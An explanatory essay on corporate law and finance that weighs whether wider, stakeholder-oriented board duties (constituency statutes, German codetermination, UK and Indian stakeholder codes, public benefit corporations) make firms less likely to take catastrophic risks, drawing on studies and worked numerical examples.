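# Do Stakeholder-Oriented Board Duties Change How Firms Take Catastrophic Risks?

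## Board duties, limited liability and catastrophic risk

A company's board of directors has final authority over its business. Directors owe legal duties to the company, and for about a century lawyers have argued over whether those duties should serve only the welfare of shareholders or also that of workers, lenders, customers and neighbors, known as stakeholders. In 1931 Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia, argued that managers hold every corporate power for the benefit of the shareholders. E. Merrick Dodd of Harvard replied a year later that business exists to serve the community, and that managers are also trustees for employees, consumers and the general public. *Stakeholder Orientation and the Cost of Debt* (Gao, Li and Ma, 2017) traces a group of American statutes back to that exchange. Several countries have passed laws that reflect Dodd's view.

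Supporters of these laws often expect boards with wider duties to take fewer dangerous risks. That would matter most where an accident could cost more than the company is worth. It is hard to establish whether boards have behaved that way, because the laws differ greatly in strength and disasters are rare.

### What a board does and whom it answers to

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so that state's law governs their boards. The Delaware Code's *Board of directors* places a corporation's business and affairs under the direction of its board. Shareholders elect the directors at annual elections. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director without giving a reason, unless the company has split its board into classes elected in different years. The board hires and fires the chief executive and sets the long-term plan. It seldom runs a plant,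 but it influences the chance of a disaster through the maintenance budget, the choice of a chief executive who does or does not want to hear bad news, and the decision to continue or stop a project.

*The Delaware Way*, the state's guide for lay readers, explains the two fiduciary duties that directors owe. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders rather than for themselves. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. The test for carelessness is gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A company's charter may also free directors from paying damages for breaches of care, though not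 for breaches of loyalty. The reasoning is that rational shareholders want directors to take business risks without being deterred by fear of a lawsuit.

The rule protects cautious boards as well as bold ones. Directors who spend heavily on safety, or who drop a profitable product because they worry about its risks, can defend the choice as good for the company in the long run, and courts will rarely demand proof.

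This discretion does not allow directors to make the corporation break the law for profit. They must also make good-faith efforts to see that the company has policies for obeying environmental, labor and criminal law and that managers follow them. This is part of the oversight duty, often called the Caremark duty after a Delaware case. An ordinary board must therefore obey a regulator's ban on a dangerous activity even if breaking it would be profitable. A wider duty adds most where a dangerous activity is still legal.

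Scholars disagree about how far American law requires shareholder primacy, the view that directors should run the firm for its shareholders. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021), in *What Does Codetermination Do?*, hold that the law does not enshrine it, and treat it as an academic doctrine that became dominant from the 1970s on. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, hold that a norm of maximizing shareholders' wealth does apply in some states, above all Delaware, but that the business judgment rule gives safety-minded managers significant leeway. The difference probably matters little to a sitting director, because shareholders choose the board and can dismiss it, which pushes directors toward profit whatever the doctrine. A law that widens directors' duties should therefore be judged by how much freedom it adds to what they already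 have, and by whether it changes shareholders' power to elect and remove them.

### Four ways to widen a board's duties

Constituency statutes permit directors to consider the interests of people other than shareholders. Ohio passed the first in 1984, during a wave of hostile takeovers that paid shareholders well but often harmed workers, lenders and towns, and more than thirty states had followed by the end of 2012. New York's version, which the New York State Senate publishes under the title *Duty of directors*, covers any action a director takes, whether or not control of the company is at stake. The director is "entitled to consider" the effects on current and retired employees, on customers and creditors, and on the company's ability to contribute to the communities where it does business, but has no duty to any of these people to consider them or to give their interests any particular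 weight. Minnesota's broader list includes "community and societal considerations". New York's does not mention people outside those communities whom a very large accident might affect.

The stakeholders listed in constituency statutes cannot enforce them. Under Pennsylvania's code, in the 2023 edition reproduced by the legal publisher Justia, directors owe their duty solely to the corporation, only the corporation or someone suing on its behalf can enforce that duty, and the stakeholder provisions give no one standing to sue. There has also been little litigation. Gao and colleagues report a search of American judgments from 1983 to 2013 that found 47 cases citing constituency statutes. Shareholders brought 24 of them, creditors of insolvent companies seven and bankruptcy trustees five. Seventeen concerned takeovers, where one would expect the statutes to matter because Delaware's courts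 require a board that is selling the company to seek the best price for its shareholders. The researchers who made the search concluded that the statutes do mark a real change in the law. The change protects directors from liability for decisions that they justify partly by other people's interests. For everyday choices about safety, the business judgment rule already gave them much the same protection.

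Codetermination gives workers votes in company decisions. Jäger and colleagues distinguish board seats from shop-floor representation, where elected councils have rights to information, consultation and sometimes joint decisions about working conditions. In Germany, which has the best-known system, large companies have a management board that runs the firm and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers. Under the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976), companies with more than 2,000 employees must give half the seats on the supervisory board to employee representatives. That means six of twelve seats in companies with up to 10,000 employees, eight of sixteen in those with up to 20,000, and ten of twenty in larger ones. Trade unions get two or three of the employee seats and executive staff get one. Employees elect all of these members, either directly or through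 delegates. A separate law gives workers a third of the seats in smaller companies with more than 500 employees.

Germany's 1976 scheme gives workers half the board seats but not quite half the power. Wooldridge (2011), in *Employee participation under German company law*, calls it "quasi-paritative". The shareholders' side can ultimately impose its own candidate as chair, who has a second vote when the board ties. Full parity exists only in German coal, steel and mining. Elsewhere in Europe workers usually hold a minority of seats, so united shareholders can always outvote them. Even so, codetermination is the only one of the four devices that needs no lawsuit. Worker directors attend meetings, see the papers and vote, but they vote for the workforce, and people living downwind of the factory have no seat.

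Stakeholder codes require or promise regard for people other than shareholders but give those people no power. Section 172 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* obliges directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success "for the benefit of its members as a whole", the members being the shareholders. In doing so they must have regard to long-term consequences, employees, suppliers and customers, the community and the environment, and the company's reputation. In its explanatory notes to the Act, the government calls this "enlightened shareholder value". It says that lip service is not enough, but that directors judge what success means and are not liable for a failure of process that would not have changed the decision. *The Stakeholder Approach Towards Directors' Duties Under Indian Company Law* (Naniwadekar and Varottil, 2016) explains that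 British directors owe this duty to the company. The company can sue them for a breach, and in exceptional cases a shareholder can sue on its behalf, but an employee or a neighbor cannot.

India's statute is much more strongly worded. Section 166(2) of its Companies Act 2013 requires directors to act in the best interests of the company, its employees, its shareholders and the community, and for the protection of the environment, without ranking them. Naniwadekar and Varottil nevertheless judge it little stronger than the British rule in practice, because stakeholders have no remedy. Only shareholders and depositors can bring class actions, and only shareholders can sue on the company's behalf. In December 2025 India's Supreme Court wrote that the section imposes a "broader fiduciary duty", in a judgment on a petition about power lines and the great Indian bustard, a bird close to extinction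 (*Conservation of Endangered Species*, reproduced by Supreme Court Observer, 2025). Nobody in that case was suing a director, so the court did not have to decide who could.

The weakest example comes from the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives that had endorsed shareholder primacy in its principles since 1997. In August 2019 it published its *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation* (Business Roundtable, 2019), in which 181 executives committed to lead their companies for the benefit of all stakeholders. The statement contains no means of enforcement. A newspaper version also said that the signatories' boards "have fiduciary duties to their shareholders" and must fulfill them.

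A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance several interests. Anthropic chose this form and OpenAI adopted it in 2025, each with further arrangements over who picks the board. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation. The people materially affected could include victims of an accident on the other side of the world.

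Enforcement is much narrower. The statute gives those people no claim against the directors. It treats a balancing decision as proper if the director was informed and disinterested and the decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This test is close to the business judgment rule. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, 2% is $2 billion. The company must report on its progress to its shareholders every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require that.

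### Who loses what in a disaster

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Large companies depend on it because it lets thousands of strangers buy a few shares each without risking their homes. It also divides the cost of a disaster very unevenly, because if a company's debts and damages exceed everything it owns, the company goes bankrupt and the people it owes bear the rest of the loss.

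Suppose a chemical company saves money on maintenance at a plant that might explode. If the plant doesn't explode, the shareholders benefit from the savings. If it does, their shares may become worthless, but they lose nothing more, and most of them also own shares in other companies. A bank that lent the company money earns no extra interest when the company does well, and may lose the loan if the plant explodes. It can protect itself in advance by charging a higher rate, taking security over the assets, or setting conditions in the loan contract.

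Workers are also fixed claimants because the firm owes them a set amount, and they gain little when it does very well and lose when it fails. They have fewer defenses than the bank. In an explosion, they can lose their jobs, the value of skills that only this employer wanted, and sometimes their lives. Families living beside the plant have no contract with the company and earn nothing from its success. After an explosion, their claims on whatever remains rank behind those of secured lenders. Their loss is an external harm, one that falls on people who neither own the firm nor deal with it.

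In economics, risk-shifting means that a firm takes gambles whose gains go to shareholders while others bear part of the losses. Gao and colleagues suggest, however, that directors who work in the company often prefer less risk than shareholders do, because so much of their wealth and their careers depend on that one firm.

Catastrophic risk is a small chance of harm so large that the firm causing it could not pay for it. Lenders and workers fear the firm's failure, so they share the neighbors' interest in avoiding harm large enough to bankrupt it, but not in limiting harm beyond that point. A lender cannot lose more than the loan, so damage of a thousand times the company's assets is no worse for the bank than damage of twice those assets, while people outside the firm bear all the additional harm.

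Most research on boards measures ordinary business risk, such as how much a firm borrows, how much its earnings vary, what interest banks charge it, and how much it spends on research that fails. The firm and its business partners bear the losses from these risks, which happen often enough to count. Ordinary risk can move in the opposite direction from catastrophic risk. A company that neglects maintenance reports higher and steadier profits until an accident happens. A drug company that loses money on nine out of ten projects has volatile earnings but may endanger nobody outside the firm. A finding that a law made firms' earnings steadier or their loans cheaper is therefore only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk, and it may mislead.

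### How a difference-in-differences study works

Much of the evidence comes from one method, difference-in-differences. It compares the change in firms that a law affects with the change, over the same period, in firms that it does not. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that banks charged firms incorporated in Ohio 2.0 percentage points above a base rate before the state's constituency statute and 1.6 points after it. The statute might have caused the fall of 0.4, or credit might simply have become cheaper everywhere. If firms incorporated in other states went from 2.1 to 1.9 in the same years, the general trend explains 0.2 of the fall. The estimate of the statute's effect is what remains:

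(1.6 − 2.0) − (1.9 − 2.1) = −0.2

Subtracting one group's change from the other's isolates the law's effect only if the parallel trends assumption holds, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the two groups moved together in the years before the law and look for anything else that affected only one group when the law took effect.

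Gao and colleagues apply the method to 35,345 bank loans made to American public companies between 1987 and 2012. The margin that banks charged fell by about 15%, or 0.29 of a percentage point, for firms incorporated in states that adopted constituency statutes, relative to firms elsewhere. Before the laws, margins in the two groups had moved in indistinguishable ways. Because states passed the statutes in different years, a single recession or boom is unlikely to be mistaken for their effect. About three quarters of the companies had their headquarters outside the state of incorporation, which makes it less likely that a local economic shock produced both the law and the change in loan prices. The researchers also reran the analysis 5,000 times, giving each state a random false date of adoption each time. None of these runs produced a fall as large as the one found with the real dates.

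This method works well for loan margins, because every loan has one and small changes show up. It works less well for disasters, which are rare. If a law halved a yearly accident risk of one in a thousand, a study that followed 1,000 firms under the law and 1,000 outside it for ten years would record, on average, about five accidents in the first group and ten in the second. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. At a yearly risk of one in a million, there would most likely be no accidents in either group, and the study could not show whether the law worked. Researchers therefore study events that are common enough to count, such as workplace injuries, pollution, fraud and bank failures. Applying their results to catastrophes requires a separate argument that the same causes are at work.

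### The question and three answers

People give three different answers to the question of whether a duty to weigh stakeholders' interests, in any of its four forms, has changed how firms take catastrophic risks.

Some hold that wider duties make firms more cautious. They argue that boards have reason to shift risk when they serve only shareholders, who collect the gains and can walk away from the largest losses. If the board also has to consider people who can only lose, the same gamble looks worse. Gao and colleagues apply this reasoning to lenders, who should charge less to a firm that is less likely to exploit them. Extending the argument to catastrophes requires believing either that directors will act on a concern nobody can enforce, or that what protects lenders and workers also protects people with no ties to the firm.

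Skeptics reply that such duties do little beyond making managers more comfortable, because a director who may appeal to anyone's interests can justify almost any decision. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect the benefit corporation to do little to stop a company that uses the public as a "mere pretext" for profit. Jäger and colleagues reach a milder version of this conclusion about codetermination, arguing that its present forms give workers little authority. The skeptics and the first camp disagree about whether boards respond to the wording of their duties or only to the people who can vote them out and take them to court.

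A third group would replace the broad duty with a narrow safety duty. Directors would have to find out about a particular danger and keep it within a limit, and would be personally liable if they did neither. The closest equivalent in current Delaware law is the oversight duty, but it has mostly concerned compliance with existing rules, so it does little about risks that are still legal. The proposal depends on whether a legislature, regulator or court can define an acceptable level of risk in advance, in industries where companies usually know more about the danger than anyone else.

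## The case that wider duties make firms more cautious

People who expect wider duties to make firms more cautious point out that employees, lenders and towns can have something to lose in a company, as shareholders do. An engineer may spend years learning a process that no other employer uses. A lender spends money finding out about a borrower, and a town may build roads and schools for a factory's workforce. In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law*, Blair and Stout (1999) call these firm-specific investments, because they have little value anywhere else, and argue that boards exist to protect all such investments.

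### The board as a mediator

Blair and Stout start from a bargaining problem borrowed from the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales. Two researchers want to develop a drug together, and each must put in time and skill that will go to waste if the venture fails. If one of them controls the profits, she can keep everything above the minimum that stops her partner from leaving. The partner foresees this and holds back. If they share control, they may waste the profits on haggling, and if they fix their shares in advance, each has a reason to slack and rely on the other's effort. The work is too unpredictable for a contract to settle every dispute beforehand.

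One solution is to give control to a third person who has no such investment in the project, and who can divide the proceeds or dismiss either researcher. Blair and Stout see the board of a public company as playing this role, which they call a "mediating hierarchy". Once the founders, workers and financiers have formed a corporation, it owns the assets, and none of them can give the board orders. The directors are trustees whose job is to strike a balance that "keeps everyone happy enough that the productive coalition stays together". They don't have to be altruists to do this, since they are well paid and lose their posts if the coalition breaks up.

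Blair and Stout write mostly about how boards divide profits, but their theory also applies to risk. A board may steady the company's earnings by hedging or by buying an unrelated business. Shareholders who already own shares in many companies gain nothing from this, but it makes bankruptcy less likely, which protects workers, managers, lenders and the directors themselves. Near bankruptcy, shareholders' interests diverge further from those of the other groups. Shareholders whose stake is almost worthless may favor a desperate gamble because they lose little if it fails.

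In support, Gao and colleagues cite a 1991 Delaware judgment, *Credit Lyonnais v. Pathe*, about the film studio MGM, which had just emerged from bankruptcy. MGM's managers had declined to rush through asset sales that the controlling shareholder wanted. The judge held that the board of a company close to insolvency owes its duty to the corporate enterprise and is not merely the shareholders' agent. Gao and colleagues report that Becker and Stromberg (2012) used the ruling as a natural experiment and found that conflicts between shareholders and lenders became less severe in Delaware companies afterwards, though Delaware decisions in 2004 and 2007 partly reversed the ruling.

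Blair and Stout's theory depends on the board's independence. They argue that where thousands of people hold a few shares each, shareholders' votes count for so little that boards in effect elect themselves. Coates (1999), in *Measuring the Domain of Mediating Hierarchy*, replied that managers or a single shareholder dominate many public companies, and that the threat of takeover probably keeps many others from fitting the model. Bratton (2021), in *Team Production Revisited*, judged the theory favorably as an account of how corporate law encourages people to invest.

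Even if the theory is right, it supports some wider duties better than others. Blair and Stout think neither shareholders nor any other group should directly control directors, so their theory fits poorly with codetermination, where workers elect some of the directors. They also believe American courts already let boards sacrifice some profit to benefit workers, lenders and towns, in which case constituency statutes would add little.

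### Why shareholders gain from risk

The finance argument is older and more exact. Jensen and Meckling (1976) asked why nobody runs a large company on $10,000 of their own money and $100 million of loans. They answered that lenders would refuse, because the owner would have a strong incentive to pick investments with very high payoffs and little chance of success. The owner would take most of the gains if the investments succeeded, while the lenders would bear most of the costs if they failed. They compared this to playing poker on borrowed money with only a small stake of one's own to lose.

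The shares of an indebted company work like a call option, which is a right, without obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. When the debt falls due, the shareholders can pay it and keep the company, or leave it to the lenders. They receive the company's value minus its debt, or nothing if the debt is larger. A wider spread of possible outcomes raises the most they might receive, while the least stays at zero. Shares therefore become more valuable as the company's value becomes more volatile, even if its average value stays the same.

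Invented numbers show how far this can go. A company has assets of 100 and debts of 80, so its shares are worth 20. It can take a gamble with an even chance of leaving it with 150 or with 30. The average result is 90, so the gamble destroys value:

Shareholders: ½ × (150 − 80) + ½ × 0 = 35, a gain of 15

Lenders: ½ × 80 + ½ × 30 = 55, a loss of 25

A board that gives lenders and shareholders equal weight refuses the gamble because the two groups together lose 10, but a board that serves only the shareholders takes it, which is called risk-shifting. Radhakrishnan, Wang and Wang, in *Stakeholder Orientation and Accounting Conservatism*, extend the argument to employees, customers and suppliers, and expect boards with wider duties to be less likely to take excessive risks or pay out too much in dividends.

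Jensen and Meckling emphasized that lenders who foresee the gamble will pay less for the company's debt at the outset, so the cost falls on the owner. Owners therefore benefit if they can credibly promise not to gamble. Wider duties might be one way to make that promise, which is why Gao and colleagues expected the lower loan margins they found. They add that a firm with a loyal workforce and stable supplier relations has fewer ways to get into trouble, which should also reassure a bank.

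Supporters press the argument hardest for banks. Leung, Song and Chen (2019), in *Does Bank Stakeholder Orientation Enhance Financial Stability?*, note that banks borrow most of what they lend and that outsiders find their assets hard to judge. Insured depositors have little reason to monitor the bank, and creditors may count on a government rescue, so banks escape much of the discipline that lenders impose on other companies. Macey and O'Hara (2003), in *The Corporate Governance of Banks*, accept shareholder primacy for companies in general but make an exception for banks. They would have bank directors owe duties to creditors as well, consider the risk of insolvency in their decisions, and face personal liability if they do not.

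Fixed claimants can also be too cautious. Macey and O'Hara quote the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who observed that people with fixed claims may gain very little from a new project, and so have poor incentives for deciding which ones to approve. Suppose the company with debts of 80 finds a project with an even chance of leaving it with 200 or 60. The average is 130, up from 100, but the lenders expect to lose 10 and would vote against it. The case for wider duties therefore supports weighing lenders' losses against shareholders' gains, but not putting lenders in charge.

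Fixed claimants also don't always agree. Gao and colleagues mention that when a company nears bankruptcy, its workers may side with the shareholders and try to keep it alive, while its lenders would rather sell the assets and recover what they can. A board that listens to workers might then take more risks.

### When the loss falls outside the firm

In all these examples the losses stay among people who have dealings with the firm, but a catastrophe can also harm people who have none. Suppose a debt-free firm worth 100 can take a project that earns 20 with probability 0.99 and causes harm of 10,000 with probability 0.01. If the disaster happens, the victims take the firm's entire 100, and nobody compensates them for the other 9,900.

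Society: 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −80.2

Shareholders: 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = +18.8

The project is terrible for society and attractive to shareholders, as the risk-shifting argument would lead one to expect. Now give the board a duty to its workers, who would lose 50 in wages and skills if the firm failed:

Shareholders and workers: 18.8 − 0.01 × 50 = +18.3

The wider duty changes the result by half a point, and the board still goes ahead. Extending the duty to lenders would not make the board more cautious. If lenders had supplied 60 of the firm's 100, shareholders would lose 40 in a disaster and lenders would lose 60, so the combined loss would still be 100.

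The board's answer changes only if it counts losses to outsiders. Let *w* be the weight it gives to a loss suffered by an outsider, compared with the same loss suffered by a shareholder or worker. The project is then worth 18.3 − 0.01 × 9,900 × *w*, or 18.3 − 99*w*, to the board, which is negative when *w* exceeds about 0.185. A board that gave outsiders a quarter of the weight it gives its own people would still make the right decision and reject the project, but one that gave them a tenth would approve it.

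With the same payoffs, a duty to insiders does block some projects that are quite likely to ruin the firm. A board that counts only shareholders refuses the project if the chance of disaster is above 16.7%, while a board that also counts workers refuses it above 11.8%. A board that counted everyone equally would refuse it above 0.2%. Most of what people mean by catastrophic risk lies between 0.2% and 11.8%, where a duty to insiders makes no difference.

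*A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation* (Magill, Quinzii and Rochet, 2015) models a firm that is large for its town or industry and can spend money on maintenance, quality control or safer design to make a breakdown less likely. After a breakdown, the firm produces less, so its customers pay more and its workers earn less. A firm that maximizes profit spends too little on prevention because it ignores these losses to customers and workers. In the version of the model with a single firm, directing managers to maximize the combined benefit to customers, workers and shareholders produces the right amount of prevention. Magill and colleagues prefer this to a government subsidy because a regulator is unlikely to know which precautions would work, while workers often do.

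Magill and colleagues also identify limits to their approach. When several firms compete, one that looks after only its own stakeholders spends too much on prevention, because it ignores its rivals' customers and workers, who benefit when it breaks down. The approach also requires well-defined groups close to the firm whose benefits can be measured. For harm to people scattered across the economy, they recommend regulation, taxes or subsidies instead. Blair and Stout's theory is limited in a similar way, since people join the team by investing in the firm, as a town does when it builds a school for the workforce. A town downwind that made no such investment has no claim on the board's attention, however much it stands to lose.

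Banks are a partial exception. An accident at a chemical plant harms outsiders and then bankrupts the firm, whereas a bank usually becomes insolvent first, and the harm spreads as other banks lose money or depositors panic. Macey and O'Hara justify their proposal partly by this external harm. A duty to keep the bank solvent would help prevent it even if directors thought only of their own creditors, though they would still take too much risk because they would ignore the losses at other banks. Evidence that wider duties made banks safer would therefore be a weaker guide to factories than it might seem.

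### Scandal, closure and lost trust

Supporters can reply that the worked example leaves out much of what insiders fear. A company that poisons its neighbors may lose its license, its customers and its best employees, and its directors may never sit on another board. Leung and colleagues give two reasons why bank directors might use a wider duty if they had one. Some will think it morally right to protect people whom a failure would hurt, and others will worry about their reputations in a small and closely watched profession. On this account, a wider duty lets directors who already want to be careful act that way without fearing that shareholders will sue.

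Fear of scandal alone cannot deter insiders from the project in the example. They would have to expect to lose more than 1,980 in total if disaster struck (the gain of 19.8 divided by the 0.01 chance of disaster), which is nearly twenty times what the firm is worth. Some directors value their reputations very highly, but once the firm has failed, its insiders have already lost most of what they could lose.

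The reply is stronger if the carelessness that makes a disaster possible also causes frequent smaller mishaps. Suppose the same project carried a 50% chance of a plant stoppage that would cost shareholders and workers 40 between them. The expected loss of 20 would exceed the 18.3 they hoped to gain, so the board would refuse the project even if it ignored outsiders. Leaking valves and poorly trained operators often cause such mishaps before a disaster, and a board that listens to its workforce is more likely to hear about them. The argument is weak for dangers that give no sign before the first disaster, and for harm that nobody can trace back to the company.

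Directors who care about outsiders for the outsiders' own sake could reach the right decision in any of these cases. The example shows how much they would have to care. None of the laws described earlier specifies how much weight directors must give to outsiders' interests, and even in a public benefit corporation the directors choose that weight themselves.

### What should happen if the argument is right

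If wider duties curb risk-shifting, the effects should appear first in borrowing, because lenders watch for it. Firms with such duties should pay less for their loans and default less often, but they won't necessarily borrow less. A cautious board might reduce its firm's debts, but cheaper credit also makes borrowing more attractive. Gao and colleagues found that firms took on more debt after their states passed constituency statutes, even as their loan margins fell. A fall in debt would fit the argument, but a better test is whether a given amount of debt became safer.

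The predictions for banks are more specific. Leung and colleagues expected banks whose boards have wider duties to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and to lend to safer borrowers. Such banks should also keep more of their earnings. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2023) report in *Stakeholder Orientation and Bank Payout Policy* that payouts to shareholders fell at banks covered by constituency statutes, mainly because the banks bought back fewer shares. A bank that has taken large risks can look as sound as its rivals for years, so a crisis provides the hardest test. Banks with wider duties should lose less in a crisis and fail less often.

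Worker directors should have a narrower effect. Under this argument, they will resist projects that threaten the company's survival and will protect jobs in a downturn, but the argument gives no basis for predicting how they will treat dangers to people outside the company.

Accidents and pollution can help show whether boards with wider duties act mainly from fear of scandal or because their directors give real weight to outsiders. Boards that mainly fear scandal should reduce harms that become public and can be traced to the company, but do little about the rest. If directors give real weight to outsiders, hidden harms should fall as well.

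## The case that wider duties change little and shield managers

In the example of the project with a 1% chance of disaster, a board that listened to shareholders and workers would reject the project only if it weighed a stranger's loss at more than about 18.5% of a shareholder's. Skeptics doubt that anything in a director's working life would lead them to give strangers' losses that much weight. They also suspect that vague duties to many people mostly help managers.

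### What directors gain by favoring shareholders

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, distinguish two things that a wider duty might mean. Under the first, directors treat workers and neighbors well because this benefits shareholders in the long run, which the British government calls enlightened shareholder value. A board that cared only about long-term profit would already do that. Under the second, directors value stakeholders' welfare for its own sake and give up some of the shareholders' money for it. Such a duty could change decisions, but directors would still choose whose welfare counts and by how much, so its effect depends on their incentives.

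Directors' pay gives them reason to favor shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita looked at twenty large companies whose chief executives sat on the board of the Business Roundtable. In 2018 these companies paid their outside directors, on average, about $136,000 in cash and $183,000 in shares. None mentioned stakeholders when explaining to investors how it had set those amounts. If a director owns $500,000 of shares in the firm with the dangerous project, approving the project raises the expected value of those shares by 18.8%, or $94,000. The 9,900 of uncompensated harm does not affect that value.

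Elections also give directors reason to favor shareholders. In 1990 Pennsylvania gave its companies a set of legal defenses against takeovers and let each board opt out of them. Bebchuk and Tallarita cite a study finding that, over the next three years, outside directors whose boards gave up some or all of the defenses were three times as likely to gain a seat on another board as those whose boards kept them all. Shareholders can also run rival candidates, and in another study the median sitting director lost an estimated $1.3 million to $2.9 million in income after such a contest. Workers and neighbors have no comparable way to reward or punish directors, and they cannot sue them.

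Chief executives have even more at stake, since shares and options make up over 60% of their average pay at the largest American companies. Only three of the twenty companies linked the chief executive's bonus to a measured outcome for stakeholders. Duke Energy, an electricity company, gave employee safety a weight of 19% and environmental incidents 0.5%. Eastman, a chemical maker, tracked process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and leaks, but let its pay committee decide how much weight to give the results. So even the companies that rewarded safety gave little definite weight to the kinds of accident that affect people outside the company.

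Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that conscience or changing boardroom customs would be enough to make directors protect stakeholders. If customs were enough, they argue, companies would not need large pay packages and shareholder votes to make managers serve shareholders. They add that directors covered by constituency statutes rarely bargained for workers' protection when selling their companies, and that most companies whose chief executives signed the Business Roundtable's statement kept guidelines that put shareholders first.

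### What defenders say in reply

Colin Mayer, a professor of management at Oxford, accepts much of this description but rejects the conclusion. In *Shareholderism versus Stakeholderism* (2020), he calls the argument circular. American law, pay and takeovers all favor shareholders, so naturally directors do too. He argues that this explains how the present system works, but not how directors would behave if companies chose other purposes and paid and judged their managers accordingly.

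He also denies that balancing interests is too hard for a board. Shareholders disagree about risk and about how long to wait for a return, so directors already weigh competing interests. He then imagines a choice between two policies. One brings enormous benefits to workers, communities or the environment, and the other brings none but earns shareholders one dollar more. A board bound to maximize shareholder value must pick the second.

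The skeptics would rather protect outsiders through regulation and taxes. Mayer replies that profit-driven companies lobby against rules and try to avoid them, so regulation works better when a company's own purpose supports the same aims. Some defenders add that boardroom reform is the practical choice because legislatures are unlikely to pass strong rules. Gatti and Ondersma (2023), in *The Perils of Reforming Corporate Law to Favor Stakeholders*, reject this argument because political obstacles to regulation do not make boardroom reform effective.

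The two sides disagree less about existing laws than their tone suggests. Constituency statutes and stakeholder codes do not change pay or elections, so Mayer has little reason to expect much from them. His reply is stronger for arrangements that change who controls the company, such as a large shareholder who sets its purpose.

### Answerable to everyone

In their 1991 book *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law*, the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel made the older objection that a manager who must serve several groups can always excuse failing one by pointing to another. They thought stakeholders could generally protect themselves through markets and contracts, a view Bebchuk and Tallarita do not share.

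Jensen (2010), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argues that it is logically impossible to maximize two things at once. If one plan earns shareholders 5 more and costs workers 3, and another does the reverse, a manager told to do the best for both groups has no way to rank the plans, and neither does anyone judging the manager afterwards.

This is a good argument against duties that assign no weights, which describes all the laws discussed so far. It doesn't rule out all wider duties, because a firm could have the single objective of maximizing the combined gains of shareholders, workers and customers, as in the model by Magill and colleagues. Jensen holds that society does best when each firm maximizes its own value, provided there are no monopolies and no external harms. Catastrophic risk violates the second condition. His reasoning still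 supports giving managers one measurable goal, but it gives no reason to think that the share price is the right one where a firm could cause a catastrophe.

Mayer thinks a company can measure its progress toward a stated purpose without putting a monetary value on everything. It can set a target for its carbon emissions and answer for missing it, as it answers for its profits. Bebchuk and Tallarita expect executives to influence the choice of targets and to prefer those they would have met anyway.

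They also describe what managers might do with more freedom. A chief executive might sell the company to a buyer who promises to keep him on, even though another would pay shareholders more, and justify the sale as better for the workforce. The sale might be better for the workforce, but only by coincidence. Corporate lawyers who advise boards have argued since the late 1970s that directors should be free to reject a takeover for the sake of employees and towns. Wachtell Lipton, one of the most prominent of these firms, replied to an early draft of the critique in *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020), restating its view that companies need to abandon shareholder primacy.

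The skeptics' two claims are in some tension. If pay and elections tie directors so closely to shareholders that a wider duty changes nothing, it is hard to see how the same duty could free managers from shareholder control. Bebchuk and Tallarita can answer that this control was never complete, and that talk of stakeholders weakens it indirectly, by persuading legislatures to restrict takeovers and large investors to side with management. On that account, the harm comes from weakening shareholders' power, and a wider duty that left their power intact would probably do neither harm nor good.

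### Managers and workers against outside owners

Pagano and Volpin (2005), in *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control*, model a more specific danger. Workers in the model make an effort only if slacking could cost them enough. A manager catches a slacker with probability *q*, and a slacker who is caught drops to *w*₀, the wage available elsewhere. If effort costs the worker *c*, the wage *w* must satisfy

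*q* × (*w* − *w*₀) ≥ *c*

The lowest wage that works is *w*₀ + *c*/*q*, so a manager who supervises less closely has to pay more.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the outside wage is $50,000 and workers value avoiding effort at $5,000. To deter slacking, a manager who catches half the slackers must pay $60,000, and one who catches a quarter must pay $70,000. With 1,000 workers, loose supervision costs the company an extra $10 million. A manager who owns 1% of the shares bears only $100,000 of that. If she would give up $1 million to avoid the trouble of close supervision, she will supervise loosely and leave the other shareholders to bear the rest of the cost. A raider, meaning an investor who takes control against the managers' wishes, would own at least half the shares and bear at least $5 million of the cost, so he would supervise closely and cut wages.

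Workers therefore prefer the manager to the raider. If she gives them long-term contracts at $70,000 that a new owner cannot reopen, the raider cannot profit by cutting wages and may not bid. Workers can also lobby against the bid or refuse to sell any shares they own. The bargain lasts after the threat has passed because high wages and loose supervision suit the manager anyway. Pagano and Volpin point out that long-term commitments to suppliers, environmental groups or charities can serve the same purpose.

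*Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* tests the theory and supports it. Where employees held substantial voting rights, managers were harder to remove and made acquisitions that destroyed value. The employees' support depended on how well the managers treated them. However, this evidence concerns shareholders' losses. The model has no clear implication for disasters, because loose supervision could let dangerous habits spread through a plant, while a raider in a hurry to save money could cut maintenance.

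### Guardians who answer to nobody

Bebchuk and Tallarita find it unworkable for most stakeholders to elect directors, which would be one remedy if directors favor whoever elects them. A large company's customers change all the time, it is unclear who would vote on behalf of people harmed by climate change, and the rest of the board could outvote any one group's director. The possible victims of a catastrophe would be even harder to organize, since they may live anywhere and most will never know they were at risk.

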